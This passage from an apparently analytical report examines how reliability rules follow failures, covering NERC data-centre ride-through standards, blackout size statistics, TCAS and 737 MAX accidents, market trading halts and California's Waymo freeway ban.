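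| CLO-002 | Owners supply the data that grid operators need from day to day and follow their instructions. Site operators and grid operators keep a working line of communication. |
| CLO-003 | Owners record the operation of their circuit breakers and set up a process for coordinating protective settings. Whoever owns the main transformer records faults there. |

None of the three requires a data centre to stay connected during a fault. They establish who is responsible and make $y$ measurable. NERC expects to put minimum ride-through requirements in a separate standard in 2027. Its working group has recommended nationwide voltage requirements, based on ERCOT's, and separate frequency requirements for each interconnection. The group also wants rules on how quickly a site must return to drawing its normal power after a fault. Under such rules, a site could switch briefly to its batteries if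 it returned to grid power promptly. Sites with flywheels and diesel engines that staff reconnect by hand would have more to change.

NERC moved much faster than usual. Its standards committee authorised the project on March 18, 2026, the public had 30 days to comment instead of the usual 45 or more, and the standards had passed their final ballot by October 15 (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

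PJM's proposal, filed on November 16, contains ride-through requirements for voltage and frequency. They would apply to computational loads of 50 megawatts or more from January 16, 2027. New sites would have to show that they comply before connecting, and existing sites would have a year to adjust. PJM (2026) maintains that the July 22 event would have been milder if data centres had already been following these rules. That is plausible because the faults were brief, but a rule would have to cover repeated dips as well as single ones to keep a site that counts dips from disconnecting.

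The 50-megawatt threshold applies to each site separately, so it doesn't address the danger of many smaller sites disconnecting at once. Seventy-eight sites of 49 megawatts could remove about 3,800 megawatts of demand from the grid, and none of them would fall under the rules. NERC's May draft set the threshold at 20 megawatts and 60 kilovolts, which would have covered them. The higher threshold leaves fewer companies to register and inspect. New data centres are often far larger than 50 megawatts, so the gap may be small, but inspectors would need data on the smaller sites to find out.

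### How long the process has taken

Some large customers had dropped off the grid during faults before July 2024. ERCOT's list of such events in Texas, in the slides from NERC's February conference (NERC, 2026), goes back to 2023. But *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) begins NERC's timeline with the July 2024 event, which led to the first detailed public review of data centres.

| Date | Step | Months since July 10, 2024 |
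|---|---|---|
| January 8, 2025 | NERC publishes its review | 6 |
| September 2025 | NERC issues a Level 2 alert | 14 |
| May 4, 2026 | NERC issues a Level 3 alert | 22 |
| July 16, 2026 | FERC orders NERC to file standards | 24 |
| July 22, 2026 | About 3,800 megawatts leave the grid | 24 |
| October 2026 | The first standards pass their final ballot | 27 |
| November 2026 | NERC and PJM file proposals with FERC | 28 |
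| January 16, 2027 | PJM's proposed start for ride-through rules | 30 |
| January 16, 2028 | PJM's proposed deadline for existing sites | 42 |

In early December 2026, almost 29 months after the first investigated event, neither NERC nor PJM had a binding ride-through rule for data centres. Counting from 2023, when ERCOT's list begins, would add roughly a year. If FERC accepts PJM's dates, a binding rule for new sites in one region will have taken 30 months. The binding rule on trees took 46 months after the 2003 blackout, partly because Congress first had to pass a law. The rule on relay settings took 79 months, and the rule on ride-through for inverters took 107.

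The review, both alerts and FERC's order came before the largest event, so the investigators had recognised the hazard in time, but they had no authority over the equipment. NERC could not order a data centre to change its settings because it had not registered any, and FERC's order only set a deadline for writing rules. A utility could have acted sooner by making ride-through a condition of connecting new sites, or by spacing out the attempts to reconnect a faulted line so that fewer dips fell within the same minute.

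The largest loss in Dominion's area also grew while the rules were being written, from about 1,500 megawatts in July 2024 to 3,800 in July 2026. PJM already serves around 10,000 megawatts of large computational load and forecasts up to 30,000 more by 2030, so a requirement that applies before a site connects will cover far more demand than one that applies only to sites already running.

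## Whether rules added after blackouts have reduced blackouts

Large blackouts in the United States did not become noticeably rarer between 1984 and 2006. In *Large Blackouts in North America*, Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) checked the records for a decline, which they thought reasonable to expect given better computers and control equipment. Their data end about six months before NERC's standards became enforceable in June 2007, so the result applies only to the years of voluntary rules.

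### Counting blackouts

NERC's files for the period contain 933 reports. Hines and colleagues merged reports of the same event, removed voltage cuts and voluntary reductions in demand, and dropped events with no recorded size, which left 547 blackouts. Utilities reported small events inconsistently, so the main test used blackouts of at least 300 megawatts. The researchers also scaled each blackout to demand in 2000, so a 300-megawatt blackout in 1984 became 498 megawatts. Scaling makes the early blackouts look larger, which should have made a decline easier to find.

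Research has found no decline in the number of blackouts, even after excluding those caused by hurricanes, ice storms, earthquakes and tornadoes. The median number of blackouts affecting at least 50,000 customers rose from 11.5 a year before 1998 to 23.5 a year afterwards. But much of that increase was among the smaller of these blackouts, and utilities may have started reporting more of them.

Hines and colleagues slightly overstated their result when they wrote that they could safely reject the idea that blackouts were becoming rarer. About 12 blackouts of 300 megawatts or more occurred each year, or roughly 135 in eleven years. Two such periods would often differ by 15 blackouts through chance alone, so the tests could easily have missed a decline of 10 or 15 percent, though they would very likely have detected a halving.

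### Why the largest blackouts matter so much

Many quantities cluster around an average, and values far from it almost never occur. Blackout sizes behave differently. For blackouts above about 1,000 megawatts, Hines and colleagues fitted a power law,

$$\Pr(\text{size}\ge S)=\left(\frac{1{,}012}{S}\right)^{1.2},\qquad S\ge 1{,}012\text{ megawatts}.$$

Each tenfold increase in size makes a blackout about 16 times rarer. In an exponential distribution, by contrast, each additional megawatt cuts the probability by the same proportion. The table compares the two distributions, with both set to give the same number of these blackouts at least twice the minimum size.

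| Size of blackout | Share under the power law | Share under the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2,024 MW | 44 percent | 44 percent |
| At least 10,120 MW | 1 in 16 | 1 in 1,800 |
| At least 61,800 MW, as in 2003 | 1 in 140 | Less than 1 in a billion billion |

A bell curve would fall faster still. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if it falls as slowly as the power law. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists similar findings from New Zealand, China, Norway and Sweden.

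Hines and colleagues extended their curve to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century blackout and got 186,000 megawatts, three times as large as the 2003 blackout. That is far larger than any blackout in the 23 years of records. The curve also has to end at some point, because a blackout cannot be larger than the interconnection it happens in.

*North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) used the same NERC records but separated East from West and corrected the sizes of four of the largest western blackouts. The exponent for the West was 0.98. If a curve with an exponent of 1 or less continued forever, the average blackout size would be infinite. In practice, the average depends heavily on whether the record includes one of the largest blackouts.

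The western grid had about five blackouts a year of more than 100 megawatts. Carreras and colleagues estimated their average size at 1,500 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 4,500. By resampling the data, they found that a ten-year average would be within 500 megawatts of the true average only slightly more than half the time.

This makes it very hard to judge the enforceable standards by blackout sizes. Suppose the standards had halved both the average size and the spread in 2007. The expected difference between the 22 years of data before and the 19 years since would be 750 megawatts, with a standard error of about 490. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, so even a halving would probably fall short of that threshold.

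Carreras and colleagues also compared the risk (probability multiplied by cost) of western blackouts above 1,000 megawatts with that of blackouts between 100 and 1,000 megawatts. If cost rises in proportion to size, the ratio of risk from the larger blackouts to risk from the smaller ones is 8 to 3. If the larger blackouts also last longer, as the researchers thought likely, the ratio is 700 to 60. Rules that prevented all of the smaller blackouts and none of the larger ones would therefore remove between 8 and 27 percent of the combined risk.

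### How a repaired grid drifts back towards its limits

Large blackouts may persist because companies use up the margin that each repair creates. In *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages*, Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008) compare this to widening a road, which relieves congestion only until more drivers start using it.

A dispatch program can use up new margin within minutes. In the earlier example of a city with two lines, the N-1 constraint limited imports to 600 megawatts. If the owner strengthens both lines so that each can carry 700 in an emergency, the program imports 700 the next time it runs and saves \$3,000 an hour. The city can still survive the loss of one line, as the rule requires, but the other line would again be at its emergency limit. If both lines fail, the city now loses 700 megawatts instead of 600.

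Growing demand has the same effect more slowly. Growth of 1.8 percent a year uses up a 20 percent increase in capacity in about ten years. Thin margins lead to failures, which prompt upgrades, and growth and trade then erode the new margins until failures start again. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) compares the result to a sandpile, which steepens as grains fall on it until it sheds avalanches of every size, and then stays near that slope. Physicists call this self-organised criticality.

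Ren and colleagues simulated the process on a 118-node model based on part of AEP's old network. Demand grew slowly through 50,000 simulated disturbances, and the model strengthened lines under one of two policies. Under the N-1 criterion, it strengthened a line whenever losing any one of ten listed components would overload that line. Under the other policy, a pure case of failure-driven specification, it strengthened lines only after they had failed in a cascade that cut off customers.

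Once the simulated grids had settled, the two policies produced almost the same distribution of blackout sizes, except that the failure-driven policy produced more small blackouts. The N-1 policy needed about four times as much line capacity per megawatt served. Lengthening the N-1 policy's list from ten losses to fifty made blackouts less frequent but barely changed their size distribution.

This result is discouraging for both kinds of rules, though the model leaves out a lot, including voltage collapse, faulty relays and operators' mistakes. Both policies also add only the capacity that the latest test or failure shows is needed, while demand keeps growing, so the grid's return to operating near its limits is partly built into the model. A regulator who required a margin that grew with demand might get a different outcome.

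Preventing small blackouts may make large ones more likely. Newman, Carreras and colleagues studied this in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* by simulating a grid that its owners keep upgrading. Carreras and colleagues later summarised the finding that some measures against small blackouts increase the probability of large ones, sometimes after a delay. A plausible reason is that small blackouts expose weak lines, which owners then strengthen. If operators avoid the small blackouts in other ways, the weak lines remain while the load on them grows.

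There is some evidence that traders and utilities do use up the real grid's margins. *Electrical Blackouts*, a 2004 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the US grid could not carry contracted power 50 times in 1997 and 1,494 times in 2002, as electricity markets opened up. NERC had also described heavily loaded lines in the 1980s. Neither observation shows that using up the margins returned large blackouts to their old frequency.

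The heavy tail doesn't prove this either, since it may have other causes. In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020), Nesti and colleagues compared the sizes of American cities with the number of customers affected by blackouts from 2002 to 2018. The tails had exponents of 1.37 and 1.31, respectively, close enough to suggest that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) also found a heavy tail, with an exponent of 1.3, in the number of failures per large event on a single utility's local network. Severe weather can damage many local lines at once without any cascade on the main grid.

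If repairs after one blackout affect the next ones for years, the sizes of blackouts should be related over time. Carreras and colleagues tested this with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 when there is no such relation and higher when large blackouts tend to follow large ones. They got 0.60 for the eastern grid, which is mild support, and 0.46 for the western grid, which is none. Weron and Simonsen objected in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* that the gaps between blackouts did not fit self-organised criticality. Carreras and colleagues replied that the gaps depend on when faults and storms strike, not on how the grid responds. The reply seems right, but it removes an objection without adding evidence for the theory. It is well established that companies use up spare capacity, but the claim that this restores the old pattern of blackouts rests mainly on simulations.

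### The record under enforceable standards

No comparable grid went without the new standards after 2007, so researchers have no control group. Fuel, weather, markets and demand changed at the same time as the rules, and the data changed too. Texas A&M University (2025) teaches engineering students that the 1984–2006 blackout records are dated, partly because researchers can no longer get the same information. NERC has collected outage data on all transmission equipment above 100 kilovolts only since 2015, according to *The improvement in transmission resilience metrics from reduced outages or faster restoration* (2025), so that series has no baseline from before enforcement.

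Recent figures look good. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) gives the hours in which operators deliberately disconnected customers during the most serious energy emergencies:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of load shedding | 22 | 71 | 56.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

Five years are too few to establish a trend when a single winter storm can dominate a year. Comparing similar hazards gives more useful evidence. Cold weather forced operators to shed load in Texas in February 2021, and again during Winter Storm Elliott, which hit the eastern half of the country in December 2022. In January 2024, arctic storms brought record-low temperatures to some areas, but operators shed no load. NERC credits the recommendations that followed the two earlier storms for this improvement.

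The rules probably helped, but the storms differed. In 2024 the Northwest imported an average of 4,900 megawatts for five days because the cold had spared the southern part of the western grid. FERC approved two of the cold-weather standards only in February 2024, a month after the storms, so companies must have prepared because of the recommendations, earlier requirements or their own losses.

NERC's findings for 2025, as summarised by the American Public Power Association (2026), were mixed. Conventional plants performed better in the hardest week of winter, partly because owners had protected them against cold. But over the whole year their forced outage rate, which measures the capability lost to breakdowns, rose to 9.2 percent, above the historical norm of 7 to 8 percent. Data centres also twice cut their demand by more than 1,000 megawatts. NERC's chief executive told Congress that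 reliability risk was still rising even though many operating measures were strong (Robb, 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*). These findings are consistent with rules reducing the hazards they were written for while new hazards appear elsewhere.

Regulators can learn faster from events that happen more often than blackouts. Relays operate often enough that their error rate can be measured every quarter. In the western grid, 4.3 percent of protection operations in the last quarter of 2025 were wrong, which WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* rates as favourable. NERC still listed relay errors as an area of concern that year, as ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) notes. A falling error rate would show that relay rules were improving relays, but not how much they were reducing blackouts.

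### Removing rules, and paying for them

An investigation gives regulators a reason to add a requirement, but removing one usually takes a separate project. NERC has carried out two large projects of this kind. The first is named after paragraph 81 of a March 2012 FERC order, which invited NERC to identify requirements that did little for reliability. In November 2013, FERC approved retiring 34 requirements from 19 standards (Order 788).

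NERC began the second project, the Standards Efficiency Review, in 2017, and two years later asked FERC to retire another 77 requirements. In Order 873, in September 2020, FERC retired 18 of them and postponed a decision on 56 about calculating how much power could move between areas. It also sent back a revised standard on line ratings, because the revision would have dropped a duty to share ratings with grid operators and planners. In 2003, FirstEnergy and its neighbours had been using different ratings for the Sammis-Star line. A requirement that looks like paperwork may have been written because of an accident, and a reviewer who doesn't know the history could easily remove it.

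Both projects looked for requirements that were redundant, administrative or of little benefit. Neither measured whether the remaining requirements had prevented outages, which would have been very hard to determine from the blackout data.

Reliable totals for the industry's compliance costs are hard to find. Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure* reports that penalties for violating standards other than the cybersecurity ones are rising, both per violation and overall. Companies also pay for staff, records, tests, tree cutting and more expensive dispatch, but much of that spending would continue without the standards.

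Costs and benefits are easier to compare for a single measure. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology proposed putting a \$25,000 sensor every ten miles along 157,000 miles of transmission line and replacing each one every five years. It put the cost at \$100 million a year, about a tenth of the estimated annual cost of blackouts, so the sensors would pay for themselves if they reduced the cost of blackouts by a tenth. That seems plausible, but blackout sizes vary so much that confirming it would take decades.

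### What investigators tend to miss

Investigators' mistakes carry over into the rules based on their findings. Someone who knows that August 14, 2003 ended in a blackout will find the warnings much clearer than the operators did. Investigators also mostly study days that ended badly, so they can establish that an alarm failed before a blackout, but not how many alarms failed in other control rooms on days when nothing happened. Without that number, it is hard to say how much a rule about alarms reduces blackouts.

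Issues in Science and Technology accused the Task Force's interim report of November 2003 of following a long tradition of blaming individuals. About 140 control centres ran the US grid, and many had the same gaps in data, tools and training. If investigators conclude that an operator made a mistake, the obvious remedy is to retrain or replace that operator, which leaves the other centres unchanged. The criticism applies less to the Task Force's final report, which dealt at length with equipment, ratings and standards.

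Another complaint was that the investigators had stopped too early. *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20*, a 2004 article reposted by Electricity Forum, says people who worked on the final report acknowledged that it focused on how the blackout began and did not fully explain how it spread. Plotting two or three seconds of the cascade took weeks, and some companies had sent incomplete data. Jack Casazza, a transmission consultant, said that if the relays had not disconnected lines, the Midwest might have kept its power, or the whole East Coast might have lost it. Anyone writing rules on how much load relays should tolerate would want to know which outcome was more likely.

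Critics also thought that FERC, which oversaw the report, had played down the effects of the electricity markets it was promoting. The 2004 essay proposed a permanent team of professional accident investigators, separate from the grid's operators and regulators.

Gerry Cauley, then NERC's director of standards, defended starting with the events in Ohio because they were easy to prevent and "so egregious that they just should have never happened". Alison Silverstein, who drafted much of the report, said that reliability meant "taking care of the basics every single day", and that this was the lesson of all the earlier blackouts. An investigator can exaggerate the importance of one tree, but the charge of hindsight is well answered by the earlier inquiries, which had repeatedly found problems with trees, poor training and missing displays.

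After the 1977 blackout, federal investigators had put the emphasis elsewhere. They considered occasional local failures unavoidable and wanted to stop them from spreading. A simple model shows what each approach can achieve. Suppose there are $N_0$ initial outages, and each outage causes $\lambda$ further ones on average, with $\lambda$ below 1. The expected total is

$$N_0(1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\cdots)=\frac{N_0}{1-\lambda}.$$

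With 100 initial outages and $\lambda=0.8$, the total is 500. Trimming trees and training operators might halve the initial outages, which would reduce the total to 250. Better relay settings and faster load shedding might instead lower $\lambda$ to 0.6, which would also give 250. But halving the initial outages only halves the number expected at the tenth step of a cascade, while lowering $\lambda$ to 0.6 cuts it by about 94 percent. Tree trimming and operator training are probably the cheaper way to have fewer blackouts, but preventing the largest ones depends more on limiting the spread. Carreras and colleagues note that a large utility can estimate the average spread of its line outages from one year of data, so regulators could check for progress without waiting for decades of blackouts.

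## The same process in aircraft, share trading and driverless cars

Investigators have also added limits to aircraft, stock exchanges and driverless cars after something went wrong. The delay between a failure and a rule has ranged from one month to nearly fifteen years, depending mainly on what people had to change and sometimes on whether anyone had died.

### Two aircraft descending together

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If two aircraft are about to meet, their units coordinate opposite manoeuvres, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". At cruising height this happens about 35 seconds before the closest approach, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The pilots carry out the manoeuvre themselves, and TCAS's calculations assume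 that they will begin within five seconds.

On January 31, 2001, near Yaizu in Japan, an air traffic controller mixed up two Japan Airlines flights and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend towards the path of a DC-10. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain obeyed the controller and the DC-10's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) puts the gap between them at about 130 feet. The two aircraft were carrying 677 people, and the last-second manoeuvres injured 100 of those on the 747.

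Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission examined the rules the captain had been given and found that the Japanese government's circular on TCAS did not state whether its advice took priority over air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) warned against manoeuvring in the opposite direction to the advice, but in a technical annex on communications equipment, not in the annex for airlines. American guidance described the "vertical chase" that could result from doing so. The right rule was therefore in documents that the captain had no reason to read.

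The commission completed its report on July 12, 2002. Eleven days earlier, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft had collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller working alone had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and just as he finished speaking, the aircraft's TCAS announced "climb". The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds later.

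Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the international rules and the Tupolev's operating manual were incomplete and partly contradictory. The manual made air traffic control the main means of avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice.

ICAO's clearer rule, that pilots must follow TCAS even when it contradicts air traffic control, took effect on November 27, 2003. That was 34 months after the Yaizu near miss and 17 months after the Überlingen collision. If ICAO had acted as quickly after Yaizu as it did after Überlingen, the rule would have taken effect in the last week of June 2002, days before the collision. That might still have been too late to retrain the Tupolev's crew, but the facts were available early. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) described the captain's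 choice in June 2001.

### The reversal that never came

A clearer rule for pilots left a second problem, in the software. TCAS can reverse its advice during an encounter, for example from "descend" to "climb", if one crew is doing the opposite of what it should. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen, 7.0, could do this, but only under certain conditions. One was that the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. For the Boeing, which had been told to descend, a reversal required

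$$z_B-z_T>100\text{ feet},$$

where $z_B$ and $z_T$ are the altitudes of the Boeing and the Tupolev. The Boeing started about 50 feet below the Tupolev, and the two then descended at similar rates, so the condition was never met. The designers had a reason for it. Frequent reversals would have made pilots trust the advice less.

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a pilot briefing from Europe's air traffic agency, lists the reversal flaw as a factor in both accidents, but the aircraft at Yaizu carried an older version that could not reverse its advice at all when both aircraft had TCAS. Yaizu showed that a crew might disobey and start a vertical chase, but it didn't test the 100-foot condition. *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008) reports that simulations had already exposed that problem early in 2000, so engineers knew about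 it a year before the near miss and more than two years before the collision.

Once monitoring teams looked for the flaw, they kept finding it. Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, count 12 known incidents from the end of 2000 onwards and note that every monitoring programme designed to detect them had found some. Two had happened at one large European airline in 14 months, or about one in every 211,000 flight hours. With an estimated 0.46 percent chance that such an incident ends in a collision, and 12.5 million flight hours a year in Europe, the expected number of collisions per year was

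$$(4.7\times10^{-6})\times(4.6\times10^{-3})\times(12.5\times10^{6})\approx 0.27,$$

or about one every four years. An estimate from two incidents is very uncertain. The 95 percent range for the incident rate corresponds to anything from one collision a year to one every 30 years. Europe had no second collision of this kind in the decade after Überlingen, when the central estimate implied two or three. The estimate may have been too high, or the new rule for pilots may have helped. Even so, a rough figure based on near misses let engineers argue for a change without waiting for more deaths.

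The monitoring also uncovered a flaw that had not yet caused an accident. TCAS sometimes announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the reverse. In 2003 an Airbus over France nearly doubled its rate of climb when it should have reduced it, and passed within 300 feet vertically and 0.8 nautical miles horizontally of another Airbus. The "Adjust" wording had itself replaced "Reduce climb", which pilots had misheard as "Climb". Version 7.1 of TCAS changed the announcement to "Level off, level off".

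Version 7.1 also checks whether the aircraft is following the advice. If it isn't, the program uses the measured rate of climb or descent instead of assuming that the aircraft will comply. It also relaxes the 100-foot condition. In simulations of the encounters that exposed the flaw, Zeitlin and colleagues found 46 percent fewer near collisions with the new logic. The old logic would have been slightly safer if pilots followed more than about 99 percent of the advice, but in Europe they followed about 80 percent.

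The standard for version 7.1 was ready in June 2008. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) required that version on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015. ICAO gave existing units until 2017. Chabert and Drévillon had calculated that fitting version 7.1 only to new aircraft would not reduce the collision risk in the short term, because most of the fleet would keep the old version. The latest starting date they modelled was January 2011, which they already considered late.

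### The 737 MAX's trim system

Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic trim program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time. It could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times the 0.6 degrees in Boeing's original safety assessment. If the pilot corrected the movement, MCAS could repeat it five seconds later. Boeing relied on pilots to recognise a false activation and respond within seconds.

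On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Bali with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser. They flew on to Jakarta. The captain's written report mentioned neither that step nor the continuous stall warning, so the mechanics did not look for the real fault. The next morning, the aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing 189 people. Indonesia's accident investigators named the incomplete report as a contributing factor. If the mechanics and the new crew had known what happened on the previous flight, they could have saved the aircraft.

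Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to switch off the motor. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a software change, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the change. On March 10, 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Its crew switched off the motor but could not move the stabiliser by hand at that speed, and apparently switched the motor back on.

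Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. The FAA cleared it to fly again on November 18, 2020, with three new constraints on MCAS. The first compares the two sensors, whose readings are $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$:

$$|\alpha_1-\alpha_2|\le 5.5^\circ.$$

The first constraint keeps MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree by more than a set amount. The second allows only one activation each time the angle becomes too steep. The third prevents MCAS from moving the stabiliser so far that the pilot cannot hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

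The sensor check is similar to the grid's N-1 criterion. A reviewer who applied that criterion to the 737 MAX's sensors, without assuming the pilot would respond quickly, could have asked for this constraint before either crash.

### Trading halts and price limits

US share prices fell by more than a fifth on October 19, 1987. Many large investors were using programs that sold stock-index futures (contracts on the future level of the market) as prices fell, and those sales pushed prices down further. There was no rule for halting trading across the whole market. In January 1988 a presidential task force recommended coordinated halts, which the exchanges introduced that October. Trading would stop for one hour if the Dow Jones index fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. By 2010 the thresholds were percentage falls, starting at 10 percent.

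On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow fell about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The fall did not reach the 10 percent threshold for halting trading, which in any case did not apply after 2:30 p.m. According to a joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about \$4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When fast traders began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, volume rose, so the program sold faster.

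A five-second pause on the futures exchange ended the fall in futures. Shares kept falling because many firms had stopped offering to buy them. Some shares of large companies traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

On June 10, five weeks after the crash and more than three months before the joint report, the SEC approved a pause for individual stocks. If a stock in the S&P 500 index moved 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. A single mistaken trade could set off a pause, however, because the rule responded only after a trade had taken place. From April 2013 the exchanges phased in price bands that prevent such trades. For most large stocks during most of the day, the price $p$ must satisfy

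$$0.95\,\bar p\;\le\;p\;\le\;1.05\,\bar p,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average price over the previous five minutes. If trading stays stuck at a limit for 15 seconds, it pauses.

Regulators could write this constraint quickly partly because it does not depend on the cause of a crash. Some researchers dispute how much the selling program contributed on May 6, and US prosecutors later charged a trader in London with manipulating the same futures that day. The price band works the same way whatever the cause, much as automatic load shedding responds to low frequency whichever plant has failed.

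It also had a side effect on August 24, 2015, when a steep fall in prices at the opening set off nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. While trading in a fund was paused, traders could not bring its price back into line with the value of its shares. The exchanges then revised how trading resumes after a pause.

### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo's driverless taxis drove into active construction zones on May 18, 2026. Restrictions and corrective measures followed, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop them entering construction zones on highways. In November, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The same week, another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways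 from November 11 until the company shows it has corrected the problem, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports.

It was already clear that cars should stay out of closed lanes, but the driverless cars seem to have had trouble recognising them. Cones, signs and parked trucks vary from site to site, and a car that misreads them can break the rule without detecting that it applies. Similarly, FirstEnergy's operators broke the 30-minute rule in 2003 without knowing that they had lost a line. A ban on freeways is much cruder, but a car can obey it using only a map.

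The DMV acted on near misses. Waymo said the incidents near the Highway 101 construction site had caused no injuries or collisions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo also found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, as *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports. The cars could still be a serious danger to road crews, who make up such a tiny share of the people a car passes that the average would barely change even if a car killed one of them.

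The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company had already halted freeway rides in California once that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That halt and the June recall had not solved the problem.

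### Why one fix took a month and another fifteen years

| Controller | First failure counted | Change | Months until in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Near miss, January 2001 | Pilots follow TCAS over air traffic control | 34 |
| TCAS | The same near miss | Version 7.1 required on existing airliners in the EU | 178 |
| 737 MAX | First crash, October 2018 | Three limits on MCAS | 25 |
| Share trading | Crash of October 1987 | Market-wide halts | 12 |
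| Share trading | Crash of May 2010 | Pauses in single large stocks | 1 |
| Share trading | The same crash | Price bands begin | 35 |
| Waymo | Construction-zone incidents, May 2026 | California freeway ban | 6 |

Updating the TCAS software took far longer than the 107 months the grid needed for a binding rule on inverters, because the new standard took years to write and thousands of aircraft belonging to many airlines then needed new units or upgrades. A rule can take effect much faster in share trading, because orders pass through a small number of exchanges and a limit there binds every trading program at once, including those nobody has inspected. Waymo should be almost as fast, since it owns and runs its whole fleet and can change its software remotely. That speed doesn't help if a fix fails or isn't ready. By November 30 Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of them still without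 a fix (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Carscoops, 2026).

Near misses are useful only if someone records them and passes them on. Exchanges log every order, so investigators can study a few bad minutes of trading whether or not anyone reports them. European analysts found the reversal incidents by combining radar data, flight recordings and reports from pilots. The mechanics received an account of the Lion Air crew's experience that left out the important part. For driverless cars, videos that other drivers film and share can make up for some missing reports. One driver's video of the Waymo car near the highway patrol spread widely online, but a car that misreads a closure on an empty road at night may have no witnesses.

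The power to stop a controller matters most before its fault has been fixed. The 737 MAX stayed in service after its first crash, and a second followed a little over four months later. Once regulators grounded the plane, no airline could fly passengers on one until it had been fixed. A regulator can also stop only part of an operation. California's DMV could restrict Waymo's cars on one kind of road and let them keep running on city streets.

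Airlines were right to keep using TCAS version 7.0 while they waited for its replacement, even though it had a known and potentially fatal flaw. Using a model of European traffic, Zeitlin and colleagues estimated that even when one of two pilots ignored the advice, version 7.0 reduced the risk of a near collision to 23 percent of what it would have been without TCAS. When both pilots obeyed, the figure was 2 percent. But because airlines had good reason to keep using version 7.0, the slow replacement left passengers exposed to the flaw for longer.

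## What a finite record of failures can teach a rule-writer

Accident investigators find a case that the current rule gets wrong, someone changes the rule, and the next failure shows whether the change was enough. Computer scientists use a formal version of this procedure and have proved under what conditions it finishes. Statisticians can estimate how much a record of failures leaves out. Optimisation researchers study a further difficulty. When a rule bans one harmful option, a program searching for the cheapest or best option may choose another that is just as harmful but not banned.

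### Learning a rule from counterexamples

Counterexample-guided synthesis is a way of writing programs automatically. A learner proposes a candidate program from a fixed set, and an oracle checks it against a specification. If the program fails the check, the oracle returns a case that the program gets wrong. The learner then discards every candidate that fails on that case and proposes another. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) analyses the conditions under which this loop ends.

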